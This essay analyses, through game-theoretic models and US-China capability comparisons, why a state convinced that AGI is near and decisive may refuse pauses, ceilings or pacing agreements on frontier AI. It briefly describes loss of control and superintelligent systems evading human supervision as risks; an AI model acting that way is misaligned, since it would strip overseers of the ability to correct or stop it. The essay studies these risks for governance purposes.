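# Why the state most convinced of AGI may be least willing to limit its own frontier development

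## What a restraint deal asks of the state that expects AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work at least as well as humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some people who fear the result want the two governments to agree on limits. In a restraint deal, each state agrees to limit its own frontier development, meaning the training of models more capable than any that exist. A hotline between the two governments or an exchange of testing methods would not be a restraint deal, because either would leave both states free to train whatever models they like.

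How much a state gives up in a restraint deal depends on how valuable its leaders think AGI would be. Suppose two governments agree to the same limit on the next generation of models. One sees AI as something like electricity, valuable because factories and hospitals use it. It gives up some performance, but its factories can carry on as before. The other, a convinced state, expects AGI within a few years and thinks it will decide the balance of power. By signing, it believes it is giving up the largest strategic prize it can imagine, perhaps shortly before it would have won it.

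A restraint deal needs the signature of the state that expects AGI, because a limit on frontier development restrains very little if the state at the frontier stays out. The other signatories would be limiting themselves while their most determined competitor kept going. But that state also has the strongest reason to refuse, since a government that expects AGI to be decisive has an incentive to push its companies to the frontier.

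There is a complication. Leaders who take AGI seriously enough to want it may also take seriously what could go wrong with it, which a sceptic has little cause to do. Misalignment is the case where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control is worse: AI systems act in ways that no human can correct or stop. A misaligned system that its operators can still shut down is a serious fault, but they can repair it. The worry grows with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because people would then be trying to supervise something better than they are at nearly everything, including evading supervision. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official statement may carry no such meaning.)

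### Pauses, ceilings and pacing

Under a pause, developers stop training more capable models for a fixed period, or until they meet a condition such as passing a safety test. A capability ceiling has no time limit and lets developers train models up to an agreed level but not past it. Regulators could define that level by test results or by the amount of computing used in training. Pacing slows frontier development, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

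A pause, a ceiling and pacing each affect a state's lead differently, where a lead is the capability gap the state believes it holds over its rival. Suppose the follower is seven months behind. If a pause forbids only models beyond the present frontier, the follower can keep training and, at its old speed, catch up in seven months, so a longer pause erases the lead. A ceiling eventually does the same, however slowly the follower moves, because the leader can't go past it. Pacing preserves the lead only if both sides slow down together. A pause could also ban the follower's large training runs, which would freeze the gap, but it would require the follower to agree to stay behind.

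### Four beliefs that can come apart

Calling a government "convinced of AGI" conflates four beliefs: that AGI is near, that it is decisive, that we will get it first, and that we can control it. A convinced state believes by definition that AGI is near and decisive, but it may not expect to get there first or trust itself to control what it builds. Whether a government would accept a limit on its own development depends on which of the four beliefs it holds.

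After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American policy circles took up the ideas of "short timelines" (AGI is imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it will come suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever builds it first will dominate for good) together, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, described the supposed mechanism in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In this account, a company builds AGI and sets it to work on improving itself. This recursive self-improvement runs at machine speed instead of the speed of human programmers, so superintelligence follows quickly, and its owner can then break into any bank, power grid or encrypted system.

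Graylin considers the story false, but his argument counts against only part of it. He says that any system, however intelligent, needs data, tools and experiments to learn anything new about the world, and experiments take time. That is a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff and the permanent dominance that is supposed to come with it, but someone could accept the argument and still expect AGI next year.

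It is hard to settle how near AGI is, partly because people define it differently. Graylin's AGI is as smart as the average person. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, set a higher standard in The Wire China in 2025, writing of systems that match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, argued in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that no memo will announce AGI, and that one can make a case that a form of it already exists. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee, including the two American models at the top of Epoch's own capability ranking. Negotiators of a treaty that used the word AGI would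 have to choose among these thresholds, and their choice would affect how far away AGI is.

A government's view of a restraint deal also depends on which of the four beliefs it holds. One that holds all four expects to win soon and safely, so a deal offers it almost nothing. If it doesn't expect to reach AGI first, a deal that stops its rival becomes attractive. If it instead doubts that it can control AGI, it has a reason to want a limit even while it leads, because its own success is one of the dangers. A government that doubts only that AGI is near gives up little by signing today, though it may want to get out once it changes its mind. A government that expects AGI to be useful but not decisive also loses little by signing, but has no strong reason to press for a deal.

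### Where the United States and China start

American companies build the most capable models. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the American leaders.

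Then in July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat the American developer Anthropic's flagship model until June on one public ranking. American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) raised the possibility that it had disappeared. A later measurement gives some support to that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best models whose trained parameters anyone can download and calculates how much earlier a proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3 the best of these downloadable models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached these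 scores earlier in private. The actual gap between the best American and the best Chinese system could therefore be larger or smaller than three months.

The size of the lead also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI, reports a wide gap in hacking between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The story of decisive advantage depends on the winner being able to break into other people's systems, so a lead in hacking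 may matter more to a defence ministry than the narrower lead in general scores.

News reports often give the US-China AI gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) took a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Percentages from different indexes are hard to compare with one another or to convert into months. On the index that Raschka used, a gap of about 8 percent in score corresponded to three months.

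Edelman said the American lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. How much a state values a lead of any of these lengths depends on whether it believes AGI is decisive. Three months is plenty if a system can improve itself from AGI to superintelligence within weeks. But even 18 months may not matter much if power comes from spreading AI through a whole economy over a decade.

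American officials speak of an AI race that their country is winning and must not lose, while the Chinese government emphasizes applications. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes China's leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." He says they think AI will transform the economy and want it in manufacturing, health care and public services, but AGI is not their overriding goal. Transformer points out that the government's AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. Graylin estimates that the United States spends more than a trillion dollars a year on AI and that China spends 50 to 80 billion.

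This contrast may come partly from circumstance rather than conviction. American export controls keep the best chips out of Chinese hands, and DW links the Chinese preference for open models built on "good enough" technology to that shortage. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly told Transformer that Chinese companies would be unwise to stake everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A government may stress applications because it doubts that AGI is coming, or because it lacks the chips and capital to pursue scale. Outside observers would see the same policy in either case, but only a government that doubts AGI is coming would stick to it if chips became plentiful.

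Some Chinese companies already talk about AGI much as American ones do. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning. His speech, which Geopolitechs translated in *Alibaba CEO*, described three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI first learns from humans, then acts in the world on goals that humans set, and finally learns directly from raw data about the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses people. Wu placed the present in the second stage. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a commentary from the day of the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence.

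A year later Alibaba announced progress on self-improvement, in a press release that LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Its model Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month on fully automated runs, designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors. After 33 cycles, the updated model scored 45 on a widely used index, up from 40. The company was training a larger model and planned more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu spoke of medicines, new materials, clean energy and a cloud business that would sell the intelligence, but he did not mention one country dominating another, which is the prospect that worries Washington. He appears to believe that AGI is near and that people will live happily with it, but not that it decides the balance of power.

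Sources disagree about how many Chinese developers are pursuing AGI. Graylin counts one or two laboratories, while Transformer lists the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba among those with AGI ambitions. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university said at a meeting in Tokyo that the big companies do pursue AGI, but that the idea does not drive Communist Party policy. The companies and the Party can also diverge in practice. Graylin says officials first rebuked DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, and changed their minds only when the rest of the world applauded.

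Opinion on the American side is also mixed. Transformer describes the Trump administration as divided over whether AGI is imminent, and one White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which a company can achieve by selling chips and software without building AGI. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in Deccan Chronicle's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026) that American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both warning of a Chinese threat and calling for an overall slowdown. AI also polls badly with the public, Edelman observed, and many towns resist the data centres that a race requires.

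Edelman also doubts that the race influences American policy as much as the speeches suggest. He thinks officials largely use it to justify decisions they had already made for other reasons. If he is right, some of the officials who talk most about winning believe in AGI less strongly than they claim, and they would give up less by accepting a limit than a government that believed what it said.

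## How belief in AGI raises the price of a limit

A small model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, can be used to quantify what a government convinced of AGI would give up by accepting a limit. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one. A country accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk.

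One of the two countries will build AGI first and receive a payoff A. The other, which can still adopt the technology, receives B. The first-mover advantage is A − B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is still first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers the misuse of AGI to make weapons, loss of control, and war between great powers.

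Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is cautious too can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while one that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The gain from accelerating is the difference between the two, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. In words, it is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth, minus the danger. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, caution brings xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating brings 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The c appears in both because the rival has already imposed it on everyone, so it cancels. Accelerating is then better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever it is better to be first. In this model, a country therefore always accelerates if its rival does, however dangerous AGI may be.

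When the inequality holds, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off by c if both held back. When c is larger, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to match the other's choice. Mutual caution can then last, but so can mutual acceleration.

### When the two states believe different things

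In RAND's model, both countries hold the same beliefs about what AGI is worth and how dangerous it is, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. This report extends the model to let those beliefs differ, using illustrative numbers. A convinced state expects a first-mover advantage of 80 and a cost of 10, while a sceptical state expects an advantage of 20 and a cost of 6. For both, x is 0.3, so accelerating against a cautious rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent.

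| What happens | Value to the convinced state (A = 100, B = 20, c = 10) | Value to the sceptical state (A = 40, B = 20, c = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 30 |
| It accelerates, its rival is cautious | 66 | 28 |
| It is cautious, its rival accelerates | 34 | 20 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 24 |

The convinced state gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 from its better chance of winning, which is more than the 10 it loses by accelerating, so it accelerates. The sceptic would gain only 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 6 it would lose, so it would stay cautious if its rival did. But its rival accelerates, and the sceptic must then choose between 20 and 24, so it accelerates too. Two sceptics could have kept to a restraint deal, but the deal fails if even one state is convinced.

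One of RAND's assumptions makes this result look more certain than it should. Both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins and builds a safe AGI. If they lost c only when an accelerating country won, the sceptic would have a reason to stay cautious, because it would have a 30 percent chance of preventing the danger. Its gain from accelerating in response would fall from 4 to 2.2, so with these numbers it would still accelerate.

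The convinced state prefers mutual caution, which it values at 60, to a race, which it values at 50. But it would gain 6 by breaking the deal, so only a penalty of more than 6 would keep it in, whereas the sceptic needs no penalty. If A rose to 200, the penalty would have to exceed 26. Conviction also increases the loss from being cheated. The convinced state drops from 60 to 34 if its rival breaks the deal, while the sceptic drops only from 30 to 20.

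The argument so far applies to a mild kind of deal, because AGI arrives in RAND's model whatever the countries choose. Mutual caution in the model therefore resembles pacing, where both slow down and one still wins. Under a capability ceiling, nobody wins, so nobody receives A. Suppose each state values the present balance of power, without AGI, at 30. The sceptic would prefer the ceiling to a race it values at 24, but the convinced state values the race at 50 and would refuse the ceiling even if it were certain that nobody could cheat. With better inspections, the convinced state could therefore agree to pacing but not to a ceiling.

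Treating the race as one between equals with even odds is another simplification. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, so the calculation changes when one of them leads.

### Expecting AGI soon

A convinced state also expects AGI soon, and this alone can undermine cooperation. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, both countries collect what their existing AI earns them and the game continues. Both start out cautious, but if one accelerates, the other accelerates in every later round.

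In the simplest case, a country earns the same from its existing AI at either pace. Cheating gives the convinced state a better chance of winning only if AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats, before its rival reacts. This advantage is worth (1 − p) × 16, where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in that round. But cheating also sets off a race, which eventually brings a loss of 10. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent, cheating is worth only 1.6, so the state keeps the deal. If the chance is 70 percent, cheating is worth 11.2, which exceeds the loss, and the state breaks the deal. With the same prize and danger, the deal fails once the chance of AGI in a single round exceeds 62.5 percent.

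The length of a round depends on how quickly the rival can notice cheating and respond. If that takes a year, a government that sees a 70 percent chance of AGI within the year will cheat. If inspectors can catch cheating within a month, the chance that AGI arrives first is just under 10 percent, assuming the same rate. Faster verification can therefore make up for shorter timelines, at least until AGI is so close that even a month's head start is worth having.

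Countries may also be unable to change course quickly. Abraham and colleagues consider the case in which each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, so no country can punish another. A state then stays cautious only if caution benefits it enough before AGI arrives. Suppose caution gives the convinced state 1 more per round than acceleration would, perhaps because customers prefer safer products. The state stays cautious if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, since 0.1 × 6 is less than 0.9 × 1. At 20 percent it accelerates.

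Cooperation is hardest when both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can punish cheating in the final round, so both accelerate in it. Because both will cheat then anyway, neither sacrifices future cooperation by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. A government that is confident about the year AGI will arrive is close to this position.

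*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND model of the United States and China, has a more pessimistic result for repeated play. It starts with a game in which each country does best by sabotaging the other, and repeating the game makes the competition worse.

### Whether conviction raises the fear as well

The table gives the convinced state four times the sceptic's first-mover advantage but less than twice its cost. One objection is that a system powerful enough to decide the balance of power should also do far more damage if it goes wrong. If the convinced state's cost were also four times the sceptic's, it would be 24. That is more than 16, so the convinced state would no longer accelerate against a cautious rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a link between rewards and costs could change the strategies.

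With x at 0.3, the result depends on whether c exceeds a fifth of A − B. How much fear of losing control that takes has to be calculated separately. c and A − B need not rise together. If a government comes to believe AGI is decisive but trusts its own engineers to control it, A − B rises and c stays the same.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought in 2024 that the potential gains from AGI would outweigh governments' fear of it. If Washington and Beijing believed in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously, he reasoned, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. He thought that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so he expected any agreement to be very unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes him in order to disagree.

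Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, answers the objection by arguing that fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race at all. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each state compares deploying AGI first with its rival doing so. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to the loser, costs 10 to build, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe. A state that deploys first expects a net loss of 10 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10). If its rival deploys an equally risky system instead, it expects to lose 40 (0.2 × 200). It therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist.

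If the loss from catastrophe doubles to 400, deploying first means an expected loss of 50 and waiting means an expected loss of 80. Deploying first is still better by 30, as before, because the catastrophe affects both choices equally. Tan calls the range of values where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Fear can even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. Suppose the state thinks its rival's system has only a 60 percent chance of being safe. The advantage of going first then rises from 30 to 70 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, and to 110 if it counts as a loss of 400. A government therefore has most reason to hurry when it is terrified of AGI but confident in its own engineers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find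 that companies behave similarly, racing above a certain market size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

Tan gets this result by leaving out the possibility that neither side deploys, so a state that waits is waiting for its rival to go ahead. In RAND's model, c also drops out once the rival accelerates, but both countries can hold back, and in that case a large c does make a difference. Tan's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a frightened state would stop alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would accept a deal that also stops its rival. In Root's model too, adding cumulative existential risks can create conditions for cooperation.

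Tan expects little from voluntary pauses because they don't change the prize, and proposes that the winner share it. If the loser were sure of half the value of AGI, a state would gain nothing by going first. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 200, a share of about 44 percent would make a racing state wait as long as a planner who cared about both sides. Promising such a share would lower A − B directly. But the state that expects to dominate the world would have to give up almost half of what it hopes to win, and the loser would have to trust it to keep its promise.

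### How large the prize is

The argument so far depends on A − B, and people disagree about its size. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might give the first mover a large advantage by suddenly producing a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). If a single breakthrough could disarm an enemy, second place would be worth very little.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think the advantage is probably smaller. They argue that progress may be gradual, whereas advocates of racing imagine a threshold and expect whoever crosses it to dominate everyone below. If progress is gradual, an AI system could confer dominance over rivals who are 15 steps behind but not over rivals who are one step behind, so winning would require a long lead. Such a lead is difficult to get, since extra computing power and data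 may bring diminishing returns at the frontier and a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs.

A follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level can stop a capable state's highest-priority operations. A rival that steals a model catches up at once, provided it has the skill to run and improve it. A rival that can't catch up may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, especially if it thinks it is about to lose for good.

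They argue that even if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one, the leader would have to control its own systems to dominate anyone, and very rapid self-improvement makes that less likely. They do not treat any of this as conclusive, because AI might help companies secure their models and more efficient training methods could still allow a leader to pull away.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate how these arguments change the incentives with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, so racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Racing is still never the worse choice, because it is worth the same as restraint if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival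 races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to agreements and deterrence to make restraint the better choice, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

They do doubt that any rival is certain to race. In 2025 they saw that governments were putting little money into frontier models and that researchers were still moving between countries. They worried that a state that raced would provoke the competition it feared. The sceptic in the table responds this way, since it would have stayed cautious and accelerates only because the convinced state does.

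Nuclear weapons may also limit what a state gains by winning the race to AGI. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's arsenal in a first strike or defend perfectly against a nuclear attack. Nobody could test a first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks, so the winner of the race still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

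If arguments like these persuaded the convinced state to cut its estimate of A − B from 80 to 40, it would gain 8 from accelerating instead of 16. That is less than the cost of 10, so it would hold back if its rival did. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever is technically true. A government that wrongly expects a wonder weapon has the same incentive to race as one that is right. Fearon and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may well be correct about the prize, but their arguments won't restrain a state they haven't persuaded.

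### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has long questioned the language of arms races. She argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that going fast is not clearly good for anyone, even selfishly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a similar idea. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both receive zero. If one side builds it, that side either wins at the other's expense or loses control, which is catastrophic for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the risk of losing control is the same.

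Breaking a pause is then a gamble between victory and catastrophe. When loss of control is unlikely, the gamble is worth taking and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides do best by holding back together. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game changes at a 10 percent risk. The essay uses this to dispute commentator Hunter Ash's claim that only someone with a "P(doom)", or estimated chance of catastrophe, well above 50 percent could want a treaty. That would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

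In the essay's model, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect where the switch comes. In RAND's model it does, because the harm of losing (B) is part of the first-mover advantage. The models differ because they define restraint differently. RAND's cautious countries still run a race that one of them loses, whereas nobody loses under a full pause, so a government that trusts the pause need not fear losing. But the essay also concedes that if losing is less bad than winning is good, and the risk of catastrophe is low, both sides may prefer racing even to a pause that both would keep, which is the same objection the convinced state has to a ceiling.

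Even if both governments are in a coordination game, they may fail to coordinate. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two countries that would almost certainly prefer for neither to arm. Neither knows exactly how strongly the other is inclined to arm, and there is a tiny chance that the other will arm no matter what. That chance is enough to make slightly less aggressive governments arm as a precaution, which leads somewhat calmer governments to arm too, and so on. Under some conditions, the result is an arms race with certainty.

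The fear can spread even to the sceptic in the table. It loses 2 by accelerating if its rival is cautious and gains 4 if its rival accelerates, so it accelerates once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. A government with the same fears but a first-mover advantage of 28 instead of 20 accelerates once that chance exceeds one in fifteen. Washington has some reason to doubt that China is cautious, since China's emphasis on applications may only reflect its shortage of chips.

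Baliga and Sjöström also find that talks can help prevent an arms race, even when no one can enforce a promise. Governments with middling inclinations to arm care most about matching the other side, and will send a hostile message to find out what it will do. Messages therefore carry some information, even though every government wants its rival unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. If governments that always arm are rare enough, talks can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. Talks achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each government already knows the other will arm whatever is said.

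## Whether being ahead makes a state more or less willing to stop

A leading state seems to have the most to lose from a limit, because it gives up an advantage that its rival does not have. Leavy (2026) takes this view of a US slowdown in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others think a leader is best placed to accept a limit, because it can slow down and still be ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that talks with China about AI safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It warns that in a close race, developers would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours extending the American lead, to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks.

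Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from a longer American lead, but its argument could still be right. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of limit in mind. A leader can accept a limit that preserves its lead, but it loses more than the follower does from a limit that uses up the lead.

### A race between a leader and a follower

Edward Roussel and colleagues model the decision in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins and keeps control of what it builds receives 1, and the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, so a C of 2 means that uncontrolled superintelligence is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. (In RAND's model,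 c was a cost that acceleration always brought. C is the size of a catastrophe that may not happen.)

In the model, a state that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The capability gap between the two states, Δ, is measured on the same scale, so if Δ is 0.1, a follower that races while the leader pauses ends up 0.05 ahead.

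Being ahead doesn't guarantee victory. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is the amount of uncertainty. With Δ and σ both at 0.1, the leader's chance is 73 percent. If it races while the follower pauses, its effective lead grows to 0.25 and its chance to 92 percent. If only the follower races, the follower's chance rises from 27 to 62 percent.

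To find out when a state will pause, suppose that its rival is pausing. Call the state's chance of winning p if it pauses too, and r if it races. Pausing is worth p + (1 − p)(1 − W), and racing is worth r(0.85 − 0.15C) + (1 − r)(1 − W). The gain from racing is the difference between them:

(r − p)W − 0.15r(1 + C).

Racing improves the chance of winning by r − p, and winning is better than losing by W. But with probability 0.15r the state wins and loses control, in which case it suffers C and also misses out on a victory worth 1. It therefore pauses if C is at least

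(W / 0.15) × (r − p)/r − 1.

Suppose W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the two states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and each will pause only if C is at least 1.6. If the gap is 0.1, the leader will pause if C is at least 0.4, while the follower will pause only if C is at least 2.8. The leader is more willing to pause because it is already likely to win. A mutual pause leaves its chance at 73 percent and makes victory safe, while racing would raise its chance by 19 percentage points but carry a 15 percent risk. The follower would more than double its chance by racing.

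The leader is much less willing to stop alone. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning drops from 73 to 38 percent, so it pauses only if C is above 4.3.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which they call worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. With a gap of 0.1, this happens whenever C is below 2.8, because the follower won't join a pause, although the leader would once C reaches 0.4. When C is between 2.8 and 4.3, the states are in "Trust", which is a coordination game. Above 4.3 they are in "Safe Harmony", where the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

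"Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races anyway, requires a larger gap. With a gap of 0.2, it occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader feels secure enough to stop alone, and the follower uses the pause to raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

The follower gambles so readily partly because, in the model, racing does it no harm unless it wins. If racing also cost money or brought sanctions, a follower that was far behind might give up. The follower is more cautious in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races. If it is not very capable, or if the rivals are only moderately hostile, it doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

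### When a limit uses up the lead

As in RAND's model, one of the two states still wins if both hold back. In this model, it wins safely, and each state has the same odds of winning as if both had raced. The pause therefore resembles pacing, or a temporary halt after which both sides resume with the gap between them unchanged.

The result changes if the pause lets the follower catch up. Suppose the pause erases the gap of 0.1, and any state that cheats does so at the start, while the gap still exists. Keeping the pause now gives each state an even chance of winning, but the leader can still get a 92 percent chance by cheating. The leader's threshold rises from 0.4 to 2.1, and the follower's falls from 2.8 to 0.3.

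| Situation (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C at which the leader pauses if the follower does | C at which the follower pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| The states are level | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gap of 0.1, the pause preserves it | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Gap of 0.1, the pause halves it | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gap of 0.1, the pause erases it | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The leader's preferred pause is therefore the one the follower likes least. If both governments have the same view of C, the easiest pause to agree on removes about 60 percent of the gap, and each side then needs a C of about 1.4. If the leader insists on keeping its whole lead, the deal becomes more attractive to the leader but less likely to happen.

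How a limit affects the leader's advantage depends on what it restricts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Like any ceiling, such a limit could let followers catch up, but a leader that was better at reinforcement learning could keep pulling ahead without crossing it.

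A cap on the computing power used to train a model would threaten the American lead more directly. Anthropic attributes much of that lead to better access to chips, and cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Under a cap, much of this advantage would be useless for training. Companies would still compete to find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power, and a follower with good researchers could catch up. To prevent this, an agreement could restrict research too, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes for a coalition led by the United States and China.

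The follower can also copy the leader's existing models by training on their outputs, as Anthropic says Chinese companies do. A limit on new models would not by itself stop this.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a lead would last under these conditions. When the leader stops, the follower closes a + δG of the gap each month, where a is the progress from its own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of the gap it closes by copying. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so a follower six months behind might need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He infers from them that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share.

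The leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's example runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader can therefore slow down a lot for the sake of caution, even without an agreement, although the gap shrinks while it does.

A 12-month pause reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, and to 27 percent if both countries pause. A mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer. A leader pausing alone uses up its lead in 12 months, but two countries can pause together for 24 months, which reduces the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has built AI that surpasses top human experts. If the follower's risky development continues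 after that, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even with the 24-month pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the United States could make the risk very small on its own. He thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement is likely to be necessary.

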